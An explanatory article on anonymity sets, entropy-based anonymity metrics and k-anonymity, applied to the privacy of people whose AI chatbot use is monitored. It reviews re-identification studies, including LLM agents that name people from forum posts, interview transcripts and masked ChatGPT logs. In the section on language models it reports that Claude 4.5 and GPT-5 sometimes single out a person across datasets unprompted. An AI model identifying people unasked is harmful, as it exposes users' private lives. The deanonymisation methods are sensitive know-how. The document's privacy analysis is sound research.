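# How large an anonymity set is enough for privacy when AI use is monitored

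## What is an anonymity set, and whom does it hide an AI user from?

An anonymity set is the group of people within which an observer cannot tell who took an action. If a voter's unmarked ballot is in a box with 399 others, the voter has an anonymity set of 400 against anyone who opens the box afterwards, and a smaller one against an official who noted the order in which the ballots went in. Cryptographers introduced the idea in the 1980s to describe how well a system hides the people who send messages through it. Researchers have since applied it to payments, elections, location records and, more recently, requests to AI models.

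Companies that run large AI models monitor how people use them, partly to catch people who want help with fraud, malware or weapons. But the same records contain medical worries, legal trouble and unpublished work. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (Pham, Sheils and colleagues, 2026) lists other ways companies use these records, including training new models and targeting advertisements. Several techniques hide each user in a crowd while keeping some way to deal with a member who does harm. How well this protects an honest user depends on the size of the crowd, which is undefined until somebody specifies who is trying to identify the user.

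### One request, several observers

Take a nurse who logs in to a chatbot from home and asks how long a sedative stays detectable in blood.

The provider, the company that runs the model or rents out the computers behind it, receives the text along with the nurse's account, her internet address and the time. Pham and colleagues note that companies often require users to register with their real identities before they can use all functions. The nurse therefore has an anonymity set of one against the provider.

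An outside researcher sees only the statistics that the provider publishes. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has a system called Clio that uses a language model to summarise conversations and compares the summaries to find patterns of use. Suppose the company publishes the share of conversations that concern medication. The nurse's anonymity set against a reader of that figure is everyone whose request could have been counted as concerning medication, which may be very many people.

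Courts and police cannot see a person's AI use at first, but they can order the provider to hand over its records. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that if someone confides in ChatGPT and later faces a lawsuit, "we could be required to produce that." The anonymity set against a court is therefore no larger than the provider's surviving records allow. It can be smaller, because a court may also demand records from the nurse's internet company or employer and compare them with the provider's.

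The public sees the request only if the nurse shares it or somebody leaks it. So a member of the public may be unable to pick her out of millions of users even though the provider knows exactly who she is. Data that a company calls anonymous may be anonymous to one of these observers but not to the others.

Some designs deliberately limit what each party can see. In *SharedRequest* (2026), a scheme for private requests to language models, an intermediary groups requests that share the same general instruction, adds decoys and sends the shuffled mixture to the provider. The intermediary can read the general instruction but not the sensitive details, which are encrypted with the provider's key. The provider can read the details but receives them in a batch of real and fake prompts. Anyone who could combine both parties' records would be another observer, for whom the anonymity set might be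 smaller than for either party alone. Decoys don't add people to the anonymity set, so a batch of 100 prompts that includes 60 fakes comes from at most 40 people.

### Three settings

Publishing summaries of AI use is the case most like publishing ordinary statistics. The anonymity set hides users from people who read the summaries, but not from the provider, which holds the underlying conversations.

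Anonymous sign-in is meant to hide the user from the provider itself, by letting her prove that she has a right to use the model without showing who she is. Mao, Liao and colleagues (2024) build such a scheme on partially blind signatures. In a blind signature, the provider signs a token without seeing it, much as an official might sign a document through a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper. When the user later spends the token, the provider can check its own signature but cannot tell on which occasion it signed. In the partially blind version, the two sides also agree on a visible part, such as an expiry date. A user then hides only among people whose tokens show the same date, and a provider that put a different date on every token would leave each user in a set of one.

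Commercial services now sell something similar under the name "unlinkable inference". They buy access in bulk and forward each customer's prompts without the customer's address or account. Two doctoral students, Ken Liu and Erik Chi, run one such effort, the Open Anonymity Project. According to Brave's podcast episode *Your AI Chats Aren't Private (And How "Unlinkable Inference" Can Help)*, the project lets people prove things about themselves online without revealing their identity.

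The remaining setting is hardware and cloud computing. A chip can sign a statement, called an attestation, about what it is and what software it runs, and a cloud customer can prove that its account has passed some check. If many chips or customers produce proofs that look alike, whoever checks a proof learns that it came from a legitimate member of the group but not which one. The observer may be a software company, the chip's manufacturer or a regulator, and each may hold different records about who bought what.

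### Blocking, linking and naming

AI users can be hidden and still be held to account, but there are degrees of accountability, and people who argue about "traceable" AI use often mean different ones.

The mildest measure is blocking. The provider refuses a request or a token stops working, and nobody learns who the user was. Blocking does not change anyone else's anonymity set.

Two acts are linkable if an observer can tell that the same person did both, even without knowing their name. A provider that can link requests can notice that someone who asked about culturing a pathogen on Monday asked about aerosol equipment on Thursday, though each request alone might look harmless. It can then block that person entirely.

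Naming attaches an identity to an act. One way to make naming possible is a group signature, which proves that some member of a group signed and lets only a designated party, the opener, reveal which one. The signer has an anonymity set of one against an opener who does this, and against anyone who can compel the opener to do it.

An anonymity set shrinks as an observer links more requests to the same person. Suppose that 1,000 people share an anonymous service, and each is online about 30% of the time, independently of the others. Suppose also that an observer, perhaps an employer who runs the office network, knows who is online at any moment. A single request leaves about 300 candidates. If the observer can link a second request to the same person, only the people online both times remain, about 91. Three linked requests leave about 28, four leave 9 and five leave 3. Real habits are less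 random than this, so the numbers are only illustrative, but linking requests would still shrink the set.

### Where the definition comes from

The term "anonymity set" goes back to Chaum (1988), in *The Dining Cryptographers Problem*. Three cryptographers at dinner learn that somebody has arranged to pay the bill anonymously. The payer is either one of them or the US National Security Agency, and they want to find out which without exposing a colleague. Each flips a coin that only he and the neighbour on his right can see, so each cryptographer sees two coins. Each then announces whether his two coins match, except that a cryptographer who is paying announces the opposite of what he sees. If the number of "different" announcements is odd, someone at the table is paying, and if it is even, the agency is. A cryptographer who is not paying learns nothing about which of the other two it might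 be.

Chaum then replaced the coins with secret keys shared by pairs of participants, which lets any number of people send messages this way. He defined an anonymity set as "seen by" a set of keys, meaning the keys an observer knows. The participants can be drawn as points and their shared keys as lines between them. When the lines whose keys the observer knows are removed, each group of participants who are still connected is an anonymity set.

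The same message can have anonymity sets of different sizes for different observers. In a ring of ten people who each share a key with both neighbours, an outsider with no keys faces a set of ten, and a member acting alone faces the other nine. Two members who pool their keys can tell which side of the ring between them a message came from. If three people sit between them on one side and five on the other, the sender hides among three or among five. If only one person sits between them on one side, that person's set is one.

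Chaum's paper also contains an early form of each grade of accountability. Participants can sign with a lasting pseudonym, which makes their messages linkable. If somebody jams the channel, the others can dispute the spoiled rounds and stop sharing keys with the culprit until that person drops out of the network, although the dispute may also expose who it was. If someone sends a threat, a court could order all participants to reveal their keys for that round. Chaum wanted tracing to be possible but difficult, so it requires the cooperation of most participants, whereas tracing a group signature with a single opener requires only one party.

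The standard definition now comes from Pfitzmann and Hansen (2010), *A terminology for talking about privacy by data minimization*. A person is anonymous when they cannot be identified within a set of people, called the anonymity set. For an action, the set is everyone who might have caused it. A footnote adds that the set depends on what the attacker knows, so anonymity is "relative with respect to the attacker". An "attacker" in this sense may be acting legally and ethically. The paper also treats linkability as relative to the attacker, and it places pseudonyms on a scale from anonymity to full accountability. Partway along the scale is the identity broker, a third party that knows who holds a pseudonym and has agreed to reveal it under stated conditions.

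By this definition, an anonymity set cannot grow after the event, assuming that observers forget nothing. If a million people sign up for an anonymous service next month, they do not help to hide a request that the nurse sent today, provided the observer knows when they joined. Pfitzmann and Hansen also usually assume that one person controls each sending device. That assumption fails in a data centre, where 10,000 indistinguishable chips may all belong to one company, so that the anonymity set contains only one customer.

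They also assume, through most of the document, that the attacker learns nothing about the sender from the content of the message. This is the assumption to worry about with an AI provider, which has to read the text to answer it. (Some systems avoid this with encryption or sealed hardware, but they are slower or limit the choice of model.) Pham and colleagues tested how much the text reveals about its author, using real conversations from WildChat, a collection of general chats with OpenAI's models, and SWE-Chat, a collection of sessions between programmers and coding agents. They played the part of a provider that knows who wrote the older conversations and receives the newest quarter without names. An embedding model turned each conversation into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the simplest attack assigned each nameless conversation to the author of the nearest known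 one.

With the threshold set so that 10% of strangers were falsely matched, the attacks correctly matched at least one conversation for 50–75% of the known SWE-Chat users and up to 10% of the known WildChat users. Random guessing did so for at most 5% and 1%, respectively. Rewriting the prompts with software to remove personal details or disguise style made little difference. One correct match out of many conversations was enough to count a user as re-identified, so these figures are not the share of conversations matched. The SWE-Chat result rests on only about 30 known users. The WildChat result, from 500 to 1,500 known users, is probably the better guide to a general chatbot.

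Knowledge about other people can also shrink an anonymity set. In *Towards an Information Theoretic Metric for Anonymity*, Serjantov and Danezis describe a small network in which five senders' messages pass through relays to several recipients. The last relay handles just two messages, one for recipient R and one for recipient S, and one of the two comes straight from the fifth sender. Without other information, any of the five could have written to S. But an observer who learns that one of the other four wrote to R can conclude that the fifth wrote to S. The set for S drops from five to one because of a fact about two other people.

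### Counting the crowd

The simplest measure of an anonymity set is the number of people in it. The OECD's catalogue of metrics for trustworthy AI describes this as the size of the crowd a target can blend into, and says it is widely used because it is simple. If an observer has no reason to suspect any one of the k people in the set more than another, a guess has a 1 in k chance of being right. k-anonymity applies the same idea to published tables by requiring every record to share its identifying attributes with at least k−1 others.

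Counting the possible senders is a good measure of anonymity only if an observer has no reason to prefer one over another. Serjantov and Danezis gave an example where a head count misleads. A mix is a server that collects messages, shuffles them and sends them on, so that an eavesdropper cannot match what goes in with what comes out. A "pool mix" holds some messages back each time. Suppose it keeps 10 in its pool, waits for 90 new ones, and then sends out 90 picked at random from the 100. Any outgoing message might have been in the pool since the beginning, so after 100 rounds with 90 new senders each, it has 9,000 possible senders, and the number grows with every round. Yet there is a 90% chance that the sender was among the latest 90, and a 99% chance that the sender was among the latest 180.

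In 2002 Serjantov and Danezis proposed entropy as a replacement for the head count, and so, independently, did Díaz, Seys and colleagues (2002), in *Towards measuring anonymity*. Entropy comes from Claude Shannon's theory of information and measures uncertainty in bits. If the observer gives person i the probability p_i of being the actor, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

The Shannon entropy of the observer's probabilities for who acted is zero when the observer is certain, and reaches its maximum, log₂ N for N people, when all are equally likely. It is roughly the average number of yes-or-no questions the observer still has to answer to find the actor.

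Serjantov and Danezis called the entropy H itself the "effective size" of the set. Andersson and Lundin, in *On the Fundamentals of Anonymity Metrics*, objected that a figure in bits does not match the number of people, and suggested 2 to the power H instead. Effective size is most useful in this second sense, as the number of equally likely people who would leave the observer with the same uncertainty. It ranges from 1 to the full size of the set. For the pool mix above it is about 129, far below 9,000.

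Díaz and colleagues instead divide H by its maximum, which gives a score between 0 and 1. They exclude members the attacker controls, since those members hide nobody, and stress that a score holds only for a specified attacker.

### A set of 1,000 with one likely member

Suppose an anonymous service has 1,000 users, and the observer thinks one of them, Anna, is the author of a certain request with probability one half. The other 999 share the remaining half equally, so each has about 1 chance in 2,000. The entropy is

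$$H = 0.5\log_2 2 + 0.5\log_2 1998 \approx 0.5 + 5.48 = 5.98 \text{ bits}$$

and the effective size is 2 to the power 5.98, about 63. By that measure Anna has lost most of her cover but still stands in a fair-sized crowd. Yet an observer who simply names Anna is right half the time.

If the observer initially considers all users equally likely to have written the text, evidence this strong must be 999 times more likely if Anna wrote it than if any given other user did. An unusual language, a rare medical condition or a distinctive piece of code could be enough. Pham and colleagues restricted their SWE-Chat tests to English partly because the few users who wrote in other languages were trivial to identify.

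The 63 comes from averaging two very different situations. An observer with a sensible strategy first asks whether the user was Anna. Half the time the answer is yes, and the search ends after one question. The other half of the time, the observer needs about ten more questions to find the user among 999 equally likely people, for a total of about eleven. The average is 5.98 questions, though no search takes six.

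In *Measuring Anonymity Revisited*, Tóth, Hornák and Vajda based their criticism of entropy on this kind of distribution. They showed that a set of n people, one with a probability of 50% and the rest equally likely, has the same entropy as a set of m equally likely people when n = m²/4 + 1. When n is 1,000, m is again about 63.

| What the observer believes | Entropy (bits) | Effective size | Score of Díaz and colleagues | Best single guess |
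|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 people, all equally likely | 9.97 | 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.1% |
| 63 people, all equally likely | 5.98 | 63 | 1.00 | 1.6% |
| 1,000 people, one at 50% | 5.98 | 63 | 0.60 | 50% |
| 1,000,000 people, one at 50% | 10.97 | 2,000 | 0.55 | 50% |

The last row shows that the large user base a company advertises does not necessarily protect every user. Adding 999,000 people raises the effective size from 63 to 2,000 but does not protect Anna any better. Pfitzmann and Hansen make the same point about "likely suspects", who are no better off however many others join.

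### Which measure for which harm

Many harms depend on the observer's best single guess. An employer who wants to dismiss a whistleblower, or a violent partner reading over someone's shoulder, does not need proof and will not work through a list of 63. Either may act on a guess that is right half the time, or even a tenth of the time. Tóth and colleagues argue that a user cares about her own messages and wants nobody to link them to her with more than some tolerable probability. They therefore measure anonymity by the highest probability that the observer can assign to anyone.

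Effective size suits an observer who must be close to certain and has to spend resources on every step, such as an investigator who needs evidence that will stand up in court. Unlike the best guess, it also reflects how the remaining probability is spread among other people. If the observer thinks Anna and one other person are equally likely, the best guess is 50%, the same as in the table, but the effective size is 2, and checking one of them is enough to identify the user. In the table, 999 others share the remaining 50%, so an investigator who rules out Anna has almost nothing to go on.

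Effective size is also useful for comparing designs. Andersson and Lundin calculated it for Crowds, a system whose members pass each other's web requests around at random before one of them delivers the request to the website. With 1,000 members, the effective size for the website is 1,000. If 10 members collude and one of them receives a request directly from the person who made it, the effective size for the colluders is 83, and their best guess at who made it is right 46% of the time. If 200 members collude in the same situation, the effective size is 38 and their best guess is right 56% of the time. The example with Anna is therefore close to how a real protocol behaves under attack.

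The score between 0 and 1 suits neither purpose well. A set of only two people gets the maximum score if both are equally likely. Díaz and colleagues tentatively suggested a minimum of 0.8, but said that no one could set such a figure without much more testing. They illustrated it with two users whose probabilities were 25% and 75%, in which case an observer who picks the likelier user is right three times in four.

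If a provider promises its users a single figure, a limit on the observer's best-guess probability is the safer choice, because it also guarantees a minimum effective size. Tóth and colleagues prove that if no member's probability exceeds 1%, the effective size is at least 100. But a set of 2,501 people can have an effective size of 100 even when the observer assigns one of them a 50% probability.

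## How have people been picked out of large groups?

An observer who wants to know who sent a request starts with everyone who could have sent it and uses facts about the sender to rule people out. A fact that is true of a share *s* of the remaining candidates provides log₂(1/*s*) bits of information, so a fact that rules out half of them provides one bit. The world has about 8 billion people, slightly fewer than 2³³, so 33 bits are enough to single out one of them.

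Common facts can identify someone when they are combined. If a service has a million users and an observer learns that the sender is left-handed, as about one person in ten is, 100,000 people remain. A second, unrelated fact that is true of one person in ten leaves 10,000, and six such facts leave about one. Each fact provides 3.3 bits of information, and identifying one person in a million takes 19.9 bits. Ten such facts would be enough to identify one person among everyone in the world.

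This works only if the facts are independent, meaning that each is still true of one in ten of the people who fit all the earlier ones. Suppose one adult in ten works nights. An observer who already knows that the sender is a nurse learns less from finding out that she works nights, because many nurses do. If a third of nurses do, the fact provides 1.6 bits of information instead of 3.3. Six facts that each leave a third of the remaining people would reduce the million to about 1,400.

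Correlation between attributes can also help the observer. Sweeney (2000), in *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*, describes a Chicago ZIP code, 60602, that consisted mainly of a retirement community. Knowing only that someone is under 65 barely narrows a search, because most Americans are, but fewer than 12 people in this ZIP code were under 65.

### Postcode, sex and birth date

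The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney bought the voter list for Cambridge, Massachusetts, for $20. It gave the name, address, ZIP code, birth date and sex of 54,805 voters. With two sexes, five ZIP codes and 36,500 possible birth dates in a century, there are 365,000 combinations, or nearly seven for every voter. Many US states were sharing hospital records without names, but these often included ZIP code, birth date and sex, so anyone with both files could look for matches. According to AboutMyInfo's *How unique am I?*, Sweeney's earliest example of a match was the medical information of William Weld, a former governor of Massachusetts.

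Sweeney then used summaries of the 1990 census to estimate that 87% of Americans (216 million of 248 million) had a combination of ZIP code, sex and birth date that no one else shared. The estimate was 53% when the town was used instead of the ZIP code.

Golle (2006), in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, repeated Sweeney's calculation and got 63% from the 2000 census and 61% from the 1990 census. Golle could not explain the gap between these results and Sweeney's, because Sweeney's paper did not describe the method in enough detail, but suspected it came from the 1990 tables, which give ages by ZIP code only in five-year bands. Golle's figures are safer to use because the paper sets out the whole calculation.

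| What the observer knows, besides sex | Share unique, Sweeney (1990 census) | Share unique, Golle (2000 census) |
|---|---|---|
| ZIP code and full birth date | 87% | 63% |
| ZIP code, month and year of birth | – | 4.2% |
| ZIP code and year of birth | – | 0.2% |
| County and full birth date | 18% | 14.8% |

The census counts the people of each sex and age in each ZIP code but does not publish their birthdays, so Golle assumed that birthdays fall evenly over the year. If *n* people share a sex, ZIP code and birth year, the chance that a given one of them shares a birthday with none of the others is

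$$\left(\frac{364}{365}\right)^{n-1}$$

The median American under 50 is in a group of about 200 people with the same sex, age and ZIP code, and has a 58% chance of being the only one in it with their exact birth date. The most anonymous man Golle found was a 21-year-old at Camp Pendleton, a military base in California, who shared his sex, age and ZIP code with 4,099 others. About 11 of them would also share his exact birth date.

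The same reasoning shows why attributes with enough bits on average don't single out everyone. Cook, in *Bits of information in age, birthday, and birthdate*, puts the three attributes at 29.7 bits, assuming they are independent. Singling out one person among 330 million takes only 28.3 bits. But if 330 million people fell at random into 2 to the power 29.7 combinations, only about 68% would have a combination to themselves. The rest would share one, usually with only one or two others. Groups that small give little privacy. Golle found that, by county and full birth date, 14.8% of Americans were unique, but 43.6% were in a group of five or fewer.

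### Films, phones and searches

A voter list can identify people in hospital records because the two share columns. Records of what people do lack those columns, but a few entries can still be enough to identify someone.

Netflix published the film ratings of 500,000 subscribers, with their names removed, for a contest to improve its recommendations. *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets* (Narayanan and Shmatikov, 2008) examined how much an observer would have to know about a subscriber to find that person's record. Its method compares the few ratings and dates the observer knows with every record in the file, gives more weight to agreement on obscure films than on popular ones, and accepts the best record only if it matches clearly better than the second best. The last step guards against false matches, which was important because the file covered only an eighth of Netflix's subscribers,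 so the person might not be in it.

Any one rating, except of a very obscure film, appears in hundreds of Netflix records, but a combination of ratings can identify a subscriber. Narayanan and Shmatikov found that for the vast majority of subscribers, no other record in the file was even similar. Two to eight ratings were therefore enough to identify someone, even when the dates were off by two weeks and some ratings were wrong. They used reviews on the Internet Movie Database, a public website, to find the Netflix records of known users, which revealed their apparent political preferences among other things.

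In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) reran the attack on samples of 1,000 subscribers. They gave it a few of each person's ratings, changed half of these by one star, and shifted the dates by up to three weeks. With eight ratings, the original method picked the right record at least 98% of the time. With two, it was right 56–60% of the time, depending on how far apart it allowed the dates to be.

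Location is even more revealing. In 2013 Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues studied the phone records of about 1.5 million people and found that four points, each a place and a time, were enough to single out 95% of them (cited in Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026, *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*). Four facts can pick one person out of 1.5 million if each narrows the remaining candidates to one in 35, and far fewer than one phone user in 35 is near a given mast in a given hour.

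When a dataset covers only a sample of the population, a record that matches someone may belong to another person with the same attributes. In 2019, Luc Rocher and colleagues, including de Montjoye, modelled how attributes go together in a population to estimate how likely a match is to be the right person. They concluded that 15 demographic attributes would correctly re-identify 99.98% of Americans in any dataset. The odds are much lower with only sex, birth date and postcode. ExpressVPN's *Anonymized demographic data can still be used to identify you* reports that the researchers' online tool gave a 54% chance of identifying a man born on 12 November 1990 who lives in ZIP code 02139, in Cambridge.

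The historical case closest to AI prompts is AOL's 2006 release of about 20 million web searches by some 650,000 users, with a number in place of each name. Within days, *The New York Times* identified one of the users, a woman in Georgia, from the places and surnames she had looked up. Ko and colleagues recently returned to these logs and removed histories in which people searched for their own names. They then chose 40 that kept mentioning the same places, jobs or interests, and gave them to an AI agent with web access. In 10 cases, the agent proposed an identity that the researchers could confirm from public evidence. They chose the 40 histories for their clues, so the result doesn't show that a quarter of AOL's users are identifiable.

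### A bomb threat at Harvard

A large anonymity set can also stop protecting someone when a second observer has a short list of candidates. According to *Harvard Student Charged With Making Hoax Bomb Threat*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Massachusetts, Harvard's police, two university officials and the president of the student newspaper received identical emails threatening a bombing at about 8:30 a.m. on 16 December 2013. The sender had used a disposable email service through Tor, free software that relays a user's traffic so that websites cannot see where it came from. As far as the email service could tell, the sender could have been anyone using Tor.

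But Harvard ran the campus wireless network and could see who had connected to Tor, though not what they did there. According to the FBI's affidavit, quoted by Connecticut Public (2013), a student had used Tor over that network in the hours before the emails arrived. He confessed to the FBI and campus police that evening and said he had wanted to avoid a final exam. The security expert Schneier (2013), in *Tor User Identified by FBI*, inferred from the criminal complaint that the FBI had obtained a list of Harvard's Tor users and gone through them one by one. He also pointed out that anyone who uses a rare security tool becomes a likely suspect.

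The list was useful because a threat that disrupted Harvard's exams probably came from a Harvard student, and very few Harvard students were using Tor that morning. If thousands had been, the police would have needed another way to choose whom to interview. The list alone didn't prove who sent the threat, since the sender could have been in a café across town. An anonymous AI service with a handful of users in one office would give the employer the same kind of list.

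An intersection attack repeats this comparison over time. Had the threats continued, each email would have given the investigators a new list, and only people on every list would have remained suspects. If *N* people use a service, each is online a fraction *p* of the time, and their habits are independent, then after *r* linked messages about

$$N p^r$$

innocent users are still on every list. With the 1,000 users and the 30% of the earlier example, six linked messages leave fewer than one innocent user, and 12 do the same to a million. So a crowd a thousand times larger survives only six more messages.

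Real habits are not independent. People who leave Tor running all day are on every list, so a sender who does the same can hide among them indefinitely. But a message sent at 4 a.m. may rule out almost everybody at once. The attack also works only if the observer knows or guesses that the messages come from one person. If each message might have a different sender, there is no reason to compare the lists.

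### What language models have changed

The Netflix attack needed a purpose-built algorithm and structured data. Ko and colleagues gave the same task to GPT-5, with plain instructions to compare films, ratings and dates. Given only two ratings, GPT-5 found the right record 79% of the time, compared with 56–60% for the original method. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 found it only 53% of the time, but did far better with four or more ratings.

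In one experiment, Lermen and colleagues tested whether an AI agent could identify people from ordinary text. They chose 338 people who post on Hacker News, a technology forum, and who link to their LinkedIn pages from their profiles. They summarised each person's posts, removed names, web addresses and other direct identifiers, and asked an agent with web search to identify the person. The agent named 226 correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly, and gave no answer for the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

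To measure the effect of crowd size, researchers built a version of the attack that searches a fixed pool of candidates. A language model turns each person's posts into a short profile. A search then finds the 100 forum accounts whose profiles are most similar to a given LinkedIn page. A language model picks the best of these or declines to choose, and a stronger model checks the choice and gives it a confidence score. The attacker can discard the less confident guesses. Out of about 89,000 forum accounts, the system found the right one for 45% of 987 LinkedIn users, with 99% of its guesses correct. An adaptation of the Netflix method found the right account for 0.1% of the users.

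| Number of candidate accounts | Share of people correctly matched, when 90% of guesses are right |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 68% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 89,000 | 55% |
| 1 million (extrapolated) | 45% |
| 100 million (extrapolated) | 27% |

The share of people the attack can find falls by about nine percentage points with each tenfold increase in the crowd. The bottom two rows extend a straight line well beyond the data and could be badly off, but the measured rows already suggest that crowd size is weak protection. When the pool grew by a factor of 89, the attack could still find about four in five of the people it could find among 1,000.

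These people had linked their own accounts, so they were probably less careful than someone who wants to stay hidden. For this reason, Lermen and colleagues think their results may overstate how many people an attacker could find in practice, though not how often a confident guess is right. People who wrote more were also much easier to find. In a test that matched Reddit users by the films they discussed, the system found 3% of those who had mentioned one film in both sets of posts and 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more, again with 90% of guesses correct.

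The attacks also work on conversations with AI. In December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 interviews in which an AI interviewer asked professionals how they used AI at work. The company had redacted some details. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, took the 125 interviews with scientists, found 24 that mentioned published work, and had an AI agent search for the publications. Li confirmed six matches by hand. Some of the matched publications were theses, which have a single author and so identify the interviewee. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents. Lermen and colleagues tried to identify 33 of the same scientists and judged that their agent had named nine correctly and two wrongly.

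Li told Anthropic the day after the release and suggested taking the interviews down. Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to publication and had been told to leave out identifying details if they wanted anonymity. It described the redaction as "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". Li notes that in another part of the dataset, the interviewer had assured participants that it would not attribute what they shared to them personally.

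Wen and Li (2026) have since gone through all 1,250 interviews. In *AgentDoxx*, they counted a match only if the agent named the same person in at least three of four runs, and found 43 matches (3.4%). This is the best available estimate for a broad group of professionals, but it's rough because nobody has confirmed the names, and an agent that makes the same mistake every time would pass the test.

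Wen and Li generated 822 artificial interviews from the web pages of real people who had taken public questions on Reddit, so the correct identities were known. The five best setups named the right person in 47–48% of the interviews. For the six strongest setups with web search, 89–97% of the answers that the model marked as high-confidence were correct. Without web access, three models whose weights anyone can download still named 15–28% of the interviewees from memory. Professors were the easiest to find and actors the hardest, perhaps because a professor's publications point to one person while a film credit is shared with a whole cast. Everyone in this test had a public profile, so the results don't carry over to the average chatbot user.

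AI models sometimes identify people without being asked to. Ko and colleagues gave models two small tables, one with identities and one without, that had one person in common. They then asked an ordinary business question, such as whether customers who write reviews spend more. Claude 4.5 pointed out the shared person in 70–80% of cases, and GPT-5 did so in up to 25%.

### Unique but unnamed

The Future of Privacy Forum, in *New Study Shows Need for De-identification Best Practices*, called Sweeney's work important but did not accept that it discredits the practice of removing identifiers. Defenders of the practice can fairly argue that a record can be unique without being linked to a name, and that the best-known attacks were on data the publisher had barely protected.

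Several well-known results show that people are unique, but naming them takes more information. De Montjoye and colleagues found that people's movements are unique. An observer who wants a name still has to know where the person was at four different times. Sweeney's 87% and Golle's 63% also count unique people, and an observer must still find them in a list that includes names.

Sweeney later tested how often that works, on volunteers who had put their DNA data and health details online. *Reidentifying Anonymous Data* (Schneier, 2013) reports that about 579 of the 1,130 profiles gave a ZIP code, birth date and sex. Sweeney's team named 241 of these, or 42%, using voter rolls and other public records. The project that held the data confirmed up to 97% of the names. The risk was still large, but uniqueness overstated it, by about half if Golle's figure applies to the volunteers.

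The second point fits some cases better than others. AOL replaced names with numbers but left the searches unchanged. The hospital records gave full birth dates, and Golle's figures suggest that giving only the year would have cut the share of people who could be uniquely identified from 63% to 0.2%. The Netflix attack is harder to dismiss, because it was designed to work even on altered data. Narayanan and Shmatikov argue that blurring the ratings enough to stop it would make them useless for predicting tastes, and that grouping similar records together, the usual protection for tables, fails completely on this kind of data.

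The newer attacks also weaken the first point. An observer used to need a suitable list of names and the patience to work through it, but an agent can now search the open web for about a dollar per person, and the interview studies were able to name participants.

### Why prompts are harder to hide than tables

The publisher of a table can see that the birth date column is risky and replace each date with the year. A prompt has no columns, and nobody can list in advance which of its details an observer will be able to check. For example, a nurse who asks a chatbot about a sedative may mention her ward, her shifts, an unusual drug and a daughter who is changing schools.

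Wen and Li tested the usual remedy, software that masks names of people, places and organisations, on 143 artificial interviews in which at least one model had already identified the interviewee. The software changed 0.4% of the characters and lowered the average success rate from 75% to 62%. On 85% of the interviews, at least one of the 12 setups still found the right person. The clues were in ordinary phrases, such as a job description next to a project and a span of years. Replacing true details with plausible false ones lowered the average to 34%, although some models noticed the contradictions and attributed them to transcript errors. False details may be acceptable in a published interview, but a nurse who changes a drug's name when asking an AI about it will get an answer about the wrong drug.

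Chatbots also prompt people to reveal more about themselves. Ko and colleagues give the example of knee pain. A search engine would return links, but an assistant asks how the injury happened, and the user may reply with when, where and during which sport. The researchers gave an agent 30 sensitive ChatGPT conversations with names and email addresses masked, but no list of candidates. The agent worked from a rough location and employer to a job and research topic, then to publications, and then matched events in the chats to a public career history. It named one person correctly, which the researchers could confirm because the chats came from a group of at most 12 people. The other conversations gave only a broad idea of who the user might be.

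One in 30 is reassuring, and most prompts are short. The median WildChat conversation in tests by Pham and colleagues contains 45 words from the user, compared with 335 words for a post in an earlier study that identified bloggers by their writing. But people have many conversations, and a single revealing one is enough to identify them. If each conversation had a 2% chance of identifying its author, independently of the others, someone with 50 conversations would have a 64% chance of being identified.

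An observer can also group conversations by author before knowing who the authors are. Pham and colleagues grouped nameless conversations that seemed to have the same author, then scored the groups from 0 to 1 on whether each contained only one author's conversations, and all of them. On WildChat their method scored 0.4–0.5, compared with 0.1–0.3 for crude methods such as random grouping. Matching conversations to known users became harder when time had passed between the old and new conversations, but it still worked much better than guessing.

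## What does k-anonymity guarantee?

A provider that publishes figures about AI use first turns its users' conversations into something like a table, with columns for age, region or topic. Since the late 1990s, publishers of tables have had a rule about quasi-identifiers, which are attributes such as postcode or birth date that do not name anyone but help to pick a person out. Sweeney's *k-anonymity* (2002) formally defines a table as k-anonymous if every combination of quasi-identifier values in it occurs in at least k rows.

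A publisher can reach a chosen k by coarsening values, such as replacing a birth date with a year, and by deleting rows that still stand out. k-anonymity then guarantees only that someone who compares the table with a voter list, the method that exposed Governor Weld's hospital records, cannot narrow a match to fewer than k rows. This assumes that the publisher knows which attributes appear in outside sources, and Sweeney conceded that a publisher can get this wrong. She also warned that other kinds of inference might still identify people in a k-anonymous table.

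### From nine raw records to groups of three

Suppose an AI provider wants to publish what its users ask about, and holds these invented records:

| User | Age | Postcode | Topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asha | 22 | 2101 | Gambling debt |
| Ben | 25 | 2104 | Gambling debt |
| Cem | 28 | 2108 | Gambling debt |
| Dora | 31 | 2101 | Divorce |
| Emil | 36 | 2104 | Depression |
| Fay | 39 | 2108 | Visa |
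| Gus | 42 | 2203 | Epilepsy |
| Hana | 44 | 2206 | Cancer |
| Ivo | 49 | 2209 | HIV |

Deleting the names would not be enough, because a neighbour who knows that Dora is 31 and lives in 2101 would find exactly one matching row. So the provider also replaces each age with a ten-year band and keeps only the first two digits of each postcode. Every combination of age and place now covers three people, and the table has k = 3:

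| Age | Postcode | Topics of the three users |
|---|---|---|
| 20–29 | 21xx | Gambling debt, gambling debt, gambling debt |
| 30–39 | 21xx | Divorce, depression, visa |
| 40–49 | 22xx | Epilepsy, cancer, HIV |

### How the same table gives people away

Asha's neighbour cannot tell which of the first three rows is hers, but still learns that she asked about gambling debt, because all three users did. k-anonymity hides which row belongs to a person, but not what the rows in a group have in common. Sweeney's own example, a table of 11 medical records with k = 2, has the same flaw, since two black women born in 1965 share a group and both have hypertension.

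The three topics in Emil's group are divorce, visas and depression. A colleague who knows that Emil has never married and is a citizen of the country he lives in would probably guess that he asked about depression. The guess could be wrong, because people also ask on behalf of friends, but Emil has much less protection than a group of three suggests.

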